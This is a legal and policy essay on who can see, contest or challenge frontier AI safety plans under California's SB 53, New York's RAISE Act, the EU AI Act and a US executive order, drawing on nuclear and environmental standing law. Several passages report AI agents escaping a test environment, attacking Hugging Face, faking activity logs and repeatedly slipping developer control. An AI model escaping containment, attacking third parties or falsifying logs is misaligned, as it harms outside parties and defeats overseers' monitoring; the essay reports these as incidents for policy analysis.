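In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety plan before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The plan had to set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", they involved governments, academics and the public in assessing risks,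 so a company could meet this commitment by disclosing that it involved none of them.

The commitments had no complaints procedure or penalties, but they probably encouraged companies to publish safety plans, as the twelve that METR compared suggest. Companies remained free to rewrite their plans. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle it through other policies. Outsiders could object only in public debate after the change.

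### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes the reasoning behind it. AI changes so fast that early rules might be ineffective, but waiting leaves people exposed, so the state lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check.

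The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a plan for "catastrophic risk". The term covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

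California's SB 53 requires the plan to cover ten subjects, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These include the company's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which protections are adequate. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this a low floor because a company can choose its own plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

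#### What the public can see

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike a chemical company under Seveso III, the developer does not have to ask the authorities before withholding information.

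The developer's published report must also give people a way to contact the company, but the law does not require the company to reply. The closest thing to consultation is an annual review of the definitions that determine who the law covers, such as "frontier model". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions, taking account of input from academics, industry and others. The review does not cover the content of any company's plan.

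California's cities and counties cannot require hearings either. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, therefore could not require a hearing on the company's safety plan.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether they had complied with their plans, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature dropped this requirement. Even under that draft, the public would have had no right to see the summary that auditors sent to the attorney general.

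#### Reporting an incident

Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, but if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will produce only an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

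SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law.

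Under the statute, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. METR's investigation found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so someone could argue that the attack belonged in this category. But the office would not have had to read or respond to a report from a member of the public that made this argument.

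Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

#### Employees who speak up

SB 53 gives its strongest individual rights to some of the developer's employees. Those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

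If a company retaliates against an employee for a warning, she can sue, seek an injunction and recover her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that retaliation for her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on any investigation to the employee who made the report.

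These rights could matter a great deal because employees know things that outsiders cannot learn from a published plan. But a court hearing an employee's case would decide whether the company had punished the employee, and could do so without deciding whether the safety plan was adequate. The new protection does not cover warnings to journalists, and employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from the public records law.

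Late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection, which Winshell (2025) criticises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects people who report a violation, so an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no rule may have less protection.

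#### Who can enforce the plan

Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company barely large enough to face the full duties. The penalties apply to developers that publish no plan, break their own plan, fail to report an incident or make misleading statements about compliance. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation, even if it is wrong.

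### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own plan

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex involved a dispute over facts as well as wording. OpenAI said the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have required extra safeguards. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

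A licensing board could have ordered OpenAI to hand over the relevant test results and questioned the experts who interpreted them. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In May OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model would get a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

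OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

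The September complaint looks stronger than the February one because a reader can check whether a report contains a tier, but not how autonomous a model is. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their plans, along with the results. OpenAI could still argue that the evaluations it published were a sufficient summary. Neither complaint is known to have led to a public finding, and SB 53 does not allow the Midas Project to ask a court for one.

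#### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

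The complaint also accuses OpenAI of violating its own internal policies. It cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and do not depend on the 50-person or billion-dollar thresholds. A state can therefore sue a developer over broken safety promises even when an incident is too small for the AI statute's reporting rules, though the public still depends on an official to decide which ones to pursue.

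Bonta had trouble getting evidence too. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI has yet to test these allegations in court. If they are accurate, a watchdog group that relies on published reports has little chance of discovering such incidents.

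### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, which she signed into law on 27 March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53, including its revenue and computing thresholds, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

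California's law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject its plan must cover, whereas the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording should make it easier to argue that a vague plan breaks the law. New York also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

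New York is also creating an office for AI within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will have to register with this office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. The office can make rules, and the Act mentions rules that would require companies to submit their plans or publish more information after an incident. A well-staffed office might eventually examine the plans critically, although the Act does not require it to approve or reject them.

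The Act gives outsiders little else. They can report incidents, which the office may review or ignore. The Act expressly creates no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue under it over violations. It also has no counterpart to California's whistleblower provisions.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes it, like the California and New York laws, as combining transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

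### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, though it does not use the term "safety plan". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

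The plans come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show another way that it complies with the EU AI Act. Signatories write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also submit a report on each model before putting it on the market.

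The public is entitled to see much less than EU officials are. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. EU residents therefore have a weaker right to see the plan than Californians do, although EU officials may see more than officials in California.

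Publishing a safety framework in one place helps readers everywhere, because people in Lisbon and Los Angeles can download the same document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the Midas Project cited under Californian law, uses the EU's term "systemic risk" throughout its contents list and covers the code's four main categories of risk.

#### Who can complain

Three articles of the Act, as adopted, deal with warnings from outside the Commission.

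Article 85, the broadest provision, lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. But these authorities supervise AI products, and only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. A complaint about a safety plan would therefore go to an authority that cannot enforce those duties. When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office has a market surveillance authority's powers over the product. A complaint might then go to the AI Office instead, but it would have to be about the product.

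Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets "downstream providers", companies that build products on another developer's model, complain about a violation of the Act. The complaint must give reasons and identify the relevant facts and rules. A firm that built hospital software on a model could use this right, but the hospital's patients could not.

Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate. Because the panel has expertise that most members of the public lack, this is perhaps the most useful of the three provisions for catching a technical mistake. However, the panel has no duty to take up concerns raised by others.

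A member of the public who fears a new model's hacking capabilities is neither a downstream provider nor on the scientific panel. They could write to the AI Office, but the EU AI Act would not oblige it to investigate or give reasons for refusing. The Act also gives them no set period to comment on a developer's report, such as the 30 days the EIA Directive provides.

### How the rules compare

The table applies the five levels of involvement to the safety plan itself or, for the federal order, to the government's review of a model.

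| Rules | Being informed | Commenting | Being consulted, with a duty to take account | Being a party | Going to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Yes, with redactions | No formal process; anyone may report an incident | No | No | Attorney general only; employees can sue over retaliation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Yes, with redactions | No formal process; anyone may report an incident | No | No | Attorney general only |
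| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary, where necessary for managing risk | No formal process; downstream companies can complain of violations | No | No | The Act creates no route for the public |
| Executive Order 14409, United States | No | No | No | No | The order creates no route for the public |

California and New York do well in the first column because a frontier AI safety plan is easier to obtain than many chemical safety reports, which residents have to request. AI regimes differ from hazardous-facility rules in the middle columns. Seveso III requires consultation on a new site and the NRC admits intervenors, but no AI regime in the table requires an official to consider an outsider's objection before a company releases a model.

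Under most of these laws, no official approves the plan or the release, which is part of the obstacle to public comment, as it is to judicial review. A comment period would require someone to read the comments and have the power to act on them.

### Changing a plan without notice

A binding safety plan offers less protection if the developer can change it freely. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to review their plans at least once a year. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Neither law requires the company to announce the change beforehand or invite comments, so a weaker rule could be in force for weeks before anyone outside the company knew.

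Signatories to the EU code must regularly reassess their frameworks and give the AI Office each updated version within five business days of confirming it. The code does not require public notice before an update either.

OpenAI says it will update its Frontier Governance Framework as models, tests and regulations develop. Frequent revision makes sense because the technology changes quickly, and a company that had to wait months for permission might delay improving its safeguards. But the state laws do not distinguish between strengthening a plan and weakening it. A company whose new model was about to exceed a threshold could raise the threshold, release the model and publish an explanation within a month. The explanation would at least be public, and the attorney general could challenge it if it were false.

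The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must offer the public a chance to request a hearing when an owner asks to change a reactor's licence, but no one has to offer a similar chance before an AI developer changes its threshold for models that could help with a cyberattack.

### The federal government's closed process

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing or permits.

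The White House decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government was already using considerable power without published rules. During the summer, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, but the government did not publish its criteria for choosing them. It also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

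Some secrecy is easy to justify, because detailed results on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker. De Mooy accepts this and points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government published the technical thresholds but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes the same approach for AI, with public criteria for which models need review, a fixed time limit and a written reason for each outcome.

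De Mooy proposes giving developers notice of a decision, an explanation and an appeal to another part of government. For the public, she proposes annual statistics, unclassified summaries and prompt notice when the government restricts a model. These measures would move the federal process into the first column of the table. But a developer has no reason to appeal when the government clears its model, and the measures would not let anyone outside the industry argue that the cleared model is dangerous.

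Bills in Congress would also rely mainly on disclosure and official checks. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees of serious incidents reported to it. An auditor could check a plan more thoroughly than most outsiders can, but would not necessarily have to consider their objections.

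Congress could extend the right to read a frontier AI safety plan to the whole country, or end it in the states that have it. The Trump administration wants a single national framework to replace the differing state laws, as Wiley notes, and SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law and is pre-empted.

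## Who could have standing to challenge a frontier AI safety plan

An intervenor at the NRC contests a licence that the company needs. Most AI laws don't require a licence, so a legislature would first have to create a decision that someone could challenge. It would then have to define who is affected enough to bring a challenge, which is hard when the hazard could reach people anywhere.

### The missing decision

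In 2008 an American retired radiation safety officer and a Spanish science writer asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. According to the law blog Conflict of Laws, they feared it might create a black hole and end the world. US law requires an environmental study before a "major federal action", and they argued that the government's $531 million contribution to the project was one. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009), the judge disagreed because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and had no role in running the machine, so there was no American decision to review, however bad the feared harm.

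An opponent of an AI model would have much the same problem, since developers in California and New York need no official approval to release one. She also could not easily challenge an official's failure to act, because federal courts generally refuse to review a decision not to enforce a law, and state courts also give prosecutors wide discretion. The federal review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so a court would probably find that its outcome had no legal effect. De Mooy proposes that each federal review end in one of five outcomes, ranging from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named legal authority. If a statute gave those outcomes legal force, a court could review them.

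A law could create a reviewable act in at least three ways.

| Reviewable act | Existing model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An official approves the plan or the release | A reactor licence | Releases have to wait, and the regulator needs enough experts to judge them |
| An official decides, within a set period, not to object | Merger review, in which companies wait before completing a deal | Silence gives a court no reasons to examine |
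| An official rules on an outsider's petition | A petition asking a US agency to make a rule | The model may already be in use when the ruling comes |

A right to petition would require the smallest change to the present laws. The US Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) began when several private organisations petitioned the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and it refused. The Clean Air Act allowed them to challenge the refusal, and the Court held that the agency had to justify it on grounds that the statute recognised. Similarly, New York could let people petition its new AI office to find a plan inadequate, require the office to give a reasoned answer within 60 days, and allow an appeal.

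The law would also need a standard for the plan to meet, which SB 53 lacks. Without one, the office could reject every petition by pointing out that the company had published a plan.

### Everyone or no one

The NRC's proximity presumption works because radioactive material from an accident thins out as it spreads. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 0.004% of the Earth's surface. Harm from an AI model has no similar geographic limit, because criminals could use the model against a hospital on another continent, and a disease engineered with its help could spread anywhere.

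If a law gave standing to anyone the harm could reach, about eight billion people would qualify. Most would probably never file a petition. Millions of people could have claimed standing at Indian Point, and very few of them ever filed, partly because they would also have needed an admissible contention. But a test that everyone passes would not identify the people with the most at stake. The manager of a water plant would have the same claim to standing as someone who was merely curious.

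In *Envirocare*, a licensing board adopted the opposite reading, holding that a grievance shared by all citizens gives none of them standing. Applied to AI, this rule would protect developers more as their models became more dangerous, since a town could contest a model that threatened only its own waterworks but nobody could contest one that threatened every waterworks in the country. The Supreme Court rejected this result in *United States v. SCRAP*, a 1973 case about railway freight rates, reasoning that otherwise nobody could challenge the most widespread injuries. Later courts have treated *SCRAP* as unusually generous on standing.

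The US Supreme Court's *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) offers a better way to divide the cases. A group of voters wanted the commission to make a lobbying organisation publish its donors and spending. The government argued that they lacked standing because every voter had the same complaint. The Court answered that widely shared harms are often abstract, such as harm to the common interest in seeing the law obeyed, but can also be concrete. If a defective product injures thousands of people, for example, each of them can still sue.

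Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by two colleagues. He thought that a complaint shared by virtually the whole population should be resolved through politics, and that allowing such lawsuits would transfer power from the executive to the courts. His objection has some force for AI, since a judge is poorly placed to decide how much risk a country should accept. It has less force where the legislature has already set a standard and the only dispute is whether a plan meets it.

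On the majority's reasoning, a person who fears that an AI-assisted attack will injure her has a concrete interest, even if everyone else shares it. She still has to show that the injury is likely and that the defendant would be responsible. The collider's opponents failed on both points in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). The Ninth Circuit called their fear speculative. It added that the US government did not control the collider, and that a ruling could not bind the European laboratory that did, because nobody had properly served the laboratory with the lawsuit. The decision is not binding precedent, but an AI case could fail for any of the same reasons.

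### The federal test

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a claimant must show three things:

- she has suffered an injury or probably will
- the defendant's conduct probably caused it or will cause it
- a ruling in her favour would probably prevent or repair it

The injury must be concrete, personal and either actual or imminent. Members of the environmental group in *Lujan* had travelled to see endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and said they hoped to return, but they lost because they had no definite plans to do so.

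#### How likely the injury must be

A 2006 case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, is a good example of a court quantifying a small risk. The EPA had exempted some uses from an international ban, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that the extra ultraviolet radiation would give some of its members cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington first dismissed the case, calculating that even if the members lived forever, the exemption would take about 12,000 years to kill one of them.

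The court granted a rehearing after the EPA's expert explained that annual figures were the wrong measure. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the judges used the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer instead. The pesticide industry's expert put it at 1 in 200,000 and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. The NRDC had nearly 500,000 members, so the expected number of cases was:

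- 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 on the industry's estimate
- 500,000 ÷ 129,000 = 3.9 on the EPA's estimate

The judges inferred that two to four members would get cancer and held that this was enough for standing. They did not decide whether courts should use this kind of arithmetic in general.

An AI petitioner would struggle to make a similar calculation. Both sides in the ozone case relied on the same quantitative model, built by the EPA's expert. There is no comparable agreed method for estimating how much a new AI model raises someone's chance of suffering a cyberattack or catching an engineered disease.

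The arithmetic also fails for a single large disaster. Suppose releasing a model had a 1-in-200,000 chance of killing everyone. Each member's risk would match the industry's figure in the ozone case, and the expected number of victims in the group would again be 2.5. But skin cancers occur largely independently, so the chance that at least one member would get cancer was about 92%. The chance that the AI disaster would harm any member is only 1 in 200,000. A court that asks whether someone will probably be injured would accept the ozone case and reject the AI case, although the AI disaster would be far worse.

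Statistics have become less useful for showing standing since then. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume that a large group must have at least one affected member and required the group to identify one. Mank (2011), a law professor, reads *Summers* as a rejection of standing based on probability and prefers to ask whether the claimant faces a "realistic threat" of harm. The NRC uses almost the same words to justify its 50-mile presumption. A realistic-threat test would suit AI better, because a petitioner could describe how an attack would happen without calculating its odds.

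#### Who causes the injury

Causation is hardest to prove when the feared harm depends on a criminal's actions. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors challenged the US drug regulator's decision to relax its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. They neither prescribed nor used it, but said they might have to treat patients who suffered complications. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing. Under the ruling, a plaintiff who objects to the regulation of others must show that those others will probably act in predictable ways that injure her.

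A developer would argue that it can't predict which criminals will misuse its model or whom they will attack. The petitioner's best reply might come from the safety plan. If the developer has found that the model gives attackers meaningful help, it can hardly call their use of that help unforeseeable. She would still have to explain why attackers would choose her.

The causal chain is shorter when a developer loses control of its own system. No outside criminal chose to use the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could trace its injury directly to OpenAI. But a past injury alone does not entitle anyone to an order about future conduct. Hugging Face would have to show that another attack was likely, and the attorney general's allegation of more than 80 losses of control during testing would help.

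Long causal chains remain a problem in climate cases too. In June 2026, a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that minors and young adults lacked standing to challenge President Trump's orders to increase fossil fuel production. The judges found the injuries too speculative to trace to the orders, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026).

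The mifepristone ruling also rejected two other grounds for standing. A group cannot gain standing by spending money on research and campaigning against a decision, work that is much of what an AI watchdog does. A court also will not grant standing merely because nobody else could sue, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that some issues may be left to the political process.

#### What a ruling could achieve

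*Massachusetts v. EPA* is more favorable to challengers on whether a court could remedy their harm. The EPA argued that regulating American cars would achieve little because emissions from China and India would keep rising. The Court held, by five votes to four, that slowing the harm was enough for standing. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defeat a challenge just by predicting that a foreign competitor would soon release a similar model, though it could argue that the reduction in risk would be too small to matter.

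The Court also relaxed the test for people whom Congress has given a procedural right. They need not show that the harm is immediate or that following the procedure would change the result, as long as the procedure protects a concrete interest of theirs. In *Lujan*, the Court gave the example of a person living beside a proposed dam, who could demand an environmental study even if the dam would take years to build, while someone at the other end of the country could not. Congress could create a similar right for AI, but it would have to identify who has a comparable concrete interest.

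#### Missing information as an injury

*Akins* suggests a way to sue without proving that a disaster is likely. The injury to the voters in that case was that they lacked information the law required an organisation to publish. Congress had let anyone complain to the election commission and let people whose complaints it dismissed go to court. A federal AI law with the same provisions could help a group like the Midas Project, which complained that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for its new models.

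In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in a case about credit reports, that missing information counts as an injury only if its absence has some adverse effect. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model could probably show such an effect more easily than a curious reader. Winning would get the claimant the missing document but would not improve the safety plan.

In the methyl bromide case, the NRDC established standing but lost because the international decisions it accused the EPA of breaking were not enforceable in US courts. The Seoul commitments on AI safety would not be enforceable there either.

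### Ways around the federal test

#### Agency hearings

Article III's standing requirement applies to federal courts, not federal agencies. The NRC follows the courts' test by choice, and Congress could tell an AI regulator to hear anyone with a well-supported objection. On appeal, however, a federal court would still apply Article III, so an expert group might get a hearing, lose, and have no right to challenge the decision in court. If the law also copied the rule in *NRC v. Texas*, the group would need to have been a party to the agency's proceeding as well as show an injury.

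#### State courts

State constitutions can allow broader standing. SCOCAblog's *Taxpayer standing in Taking Offense and OSPD v. Bonta* (2025) explains that California's constitution has no equivalent of Article III because the state's courts have general powers, while federal courts have only those the US Constitution gives them. A Californian who wants a writ of mandate, which orders a public body to perform its duty, must normally have a special interest in the case. The California Supreme Court's *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011) confirmed an exception called public-interest standing, under which wanting the law carried out can be enough when the duty is public.

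This route is less secure than it was in 2011. In November 2025, the same court ruled in *Taking Offense v. State of California* that a statute allowing taxpayers to sue local governments did not let them sue the state. The ruling left several pending cases uncertain (Bloomberg Government, *California Supreme Court Ruling Leaves Taxpayer Standing in Flux*, 2025). According to CaseMine, a legal database, the court deliberately left open whether broader taxpayer or public-interest standing survives, and encouraged the legislature to clarify the law. In February 2026, the court sent another taxpayer case back to a lower court for reconsideration (Ettinger, *Supreme Court un-grants review in taxpayer standing case*, 2026).

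Public-interest standing also applies only to public bodies that have a legal duty to act. Under SB 53, a Californian might use it to make the emergency office produce its annual summary, but could not use it to make the office assess a company's plan, because no law requires the office to do that.

California's legislature could solve the problem by amending SB 53 to give residents an explicit right to challenge a plan. Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* describes a January 2026 decision in which a state appeals court held that people could sue over unlawful background checks without proving harm, because the statute guaranteed them at least $10,000. Public Justice, a legal charity that won a similar case against Walmart, says California's appeals courts have disagreed about whether claimants need a further injury. Clear wording in SB 53 would avoid much of that dispute.

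#### Associations

The European Court of Human Rights found another solution in April 2024, in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual members argued that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The Court rejected the individuals' complaints because they had not shown that they were affected severely enough. It allowed the association's complaint without requiring its members to meet that test, and ruled that Switzerland had violated their rights.

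To qualify, an association must be lawfully established, exist to defend people's rights against the threat, and be able to represent those affected. These conditions exclude groups created for a single lawsuit but let one association speak for many people who face the same danger. The Aarhus Convention's special standing for environmental groups has a similar effect.

The Court based its decision on the particular features of climate change, and nobody knows whether it would extend the reasoning to AI. An association would also have to sue a government for failing to protect people, not a developer for writing a weak plan. The Swiss women first petitioned their government in 2016 and waited more than seven years for the ruling, and an AI safety plan might change many times in that period.

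### The possible challengers

**Users** have the clearest connection with a developer because they have a contract and often pay. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue if they lost money or property through an unlawful or misleading business practice. Someone who bought a subscription because of a false safety promise might qualify. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by the privacy association IAPP, expects consumers to use SB 53 disclosures as evidence in such cases. The California Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to decide whether a company's use of someone's personal data for marketing can count as an economic injury, according to GMSR's *Yeh v. Twitter, Inc.* A ruling for the claimant could allow users who pay nothing to sue. But a refund for a misleading subscription has little to do with the danger to people who never used the model.

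**Workers** on a developer's safety staff know the most and already have some protection if they report a danger. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may suffer a real injury, but not the kind that a law about catastrophic accidents is meant to prevent. Trade unions could still be useful challengers. They were among the first intervenors in a US reactor case, at Fermi 1. They also have members in hospitals and power stations, and money to hire experts.

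**People in exposed sectors** are the nearest equivalent to a reactor's neighbours. An AI-assisted cyberattack is more likely to target a hospital, bank or electricity network than a randomly chosen household. The operators of these systems can describe the damage an attack would do, and many have already suffered one. Their customers and patients face the same danger but would find it harder to show how an attack would affect them.

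**Expert groups** would probably write the best contentions, but they have the weakest standing under the federal test because knowing about a danger isn't an injury. Discretionary intervention was supposed to admit them to NRC hearings, but licensing boards almost never used it. A legislature could follow the Aarhus approach and admit groups that met published conditions on expertise and independence. Membership would be a poor condition for AI, because a research institute with twelve staff may have no members.

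**States** have the strongest position in federal court. The Supreme Court gave Massachusetts special treatment because it was a sovereign state that had surrendered some powers to the federal government, and because it owned much of the threatened coast. Sea levels had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres during the twentieth century and had already begun to cover its land. A state challenging an AI decision could point to risks to its own computer networks and public hospitals.

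States can also pay for a long case, as New York did at Indian Point. But courts may not always welcome them. Myers and Smith (2024) ask in the title of their article on state standing since the Massachusetts case whether "special solicitude" has turned into "special hostility". A state government may also hesitate to challenge a company that employs thousands of its voters.

**Foreign residents** face the same danger as Americans from a model developed in San Francisco but cannot vote in the United States. Nuclear law has dealt with this problem on a small scale. The 50-mile circle around the Fermi site includes Windsor, Ontario, and an Ontario group joined the petition against a proposed third reactor at the site. In Europe, the 1991 Espoo Convention requires a country assessing a project with cross-border effects to give people in the affected country a chance to comment equivalent to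 that of its own public.

Human rights law is less helpful. On the day it decided the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because those countries did not have jurisdiction over the applicants. An AI law could let foreigners submit petitions, but a legislature has little political reason to spend public money on people who can't vote for it. Foreign governments are more likely to be heard, through diplomacy if not in court.

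**Neighbours of data centres** have by far the most practical influence, but over data centres rather than safety plans. They can speak at planning hearings and, in some places, vote on local measures. On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the industry on nearly all of them, and that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B, a news organisation, opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

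None of these votes concerned what the models could do. A planning board can refuse a building that would use too much water, but it usually has no power to decide whether a developer has adequately tested its model for biological weapons risk. The neighbours are no more exposed to that risk than anyone else, since a company can train a model in one state and run it in another. If a town rejects the building, the company can look for another town.

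A nuclear case suggests that ordinary local harms could still give people standing. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned reactors challenged a federal law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. The Supreme Court gave them standing because the reactors would warm the local lakes and release small amounts of radiation, so it did not have to decide whether the risk of an accident was enough. If a law made a data centre's permit depend on an approved safety plan, noise or water use might similarly give neighbours standing to contest the plan. But their stake would come only from living nearby, and California's SB 53 prevents cities in the state from adopting such a condition themselves.

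### One petition under three sets of rules

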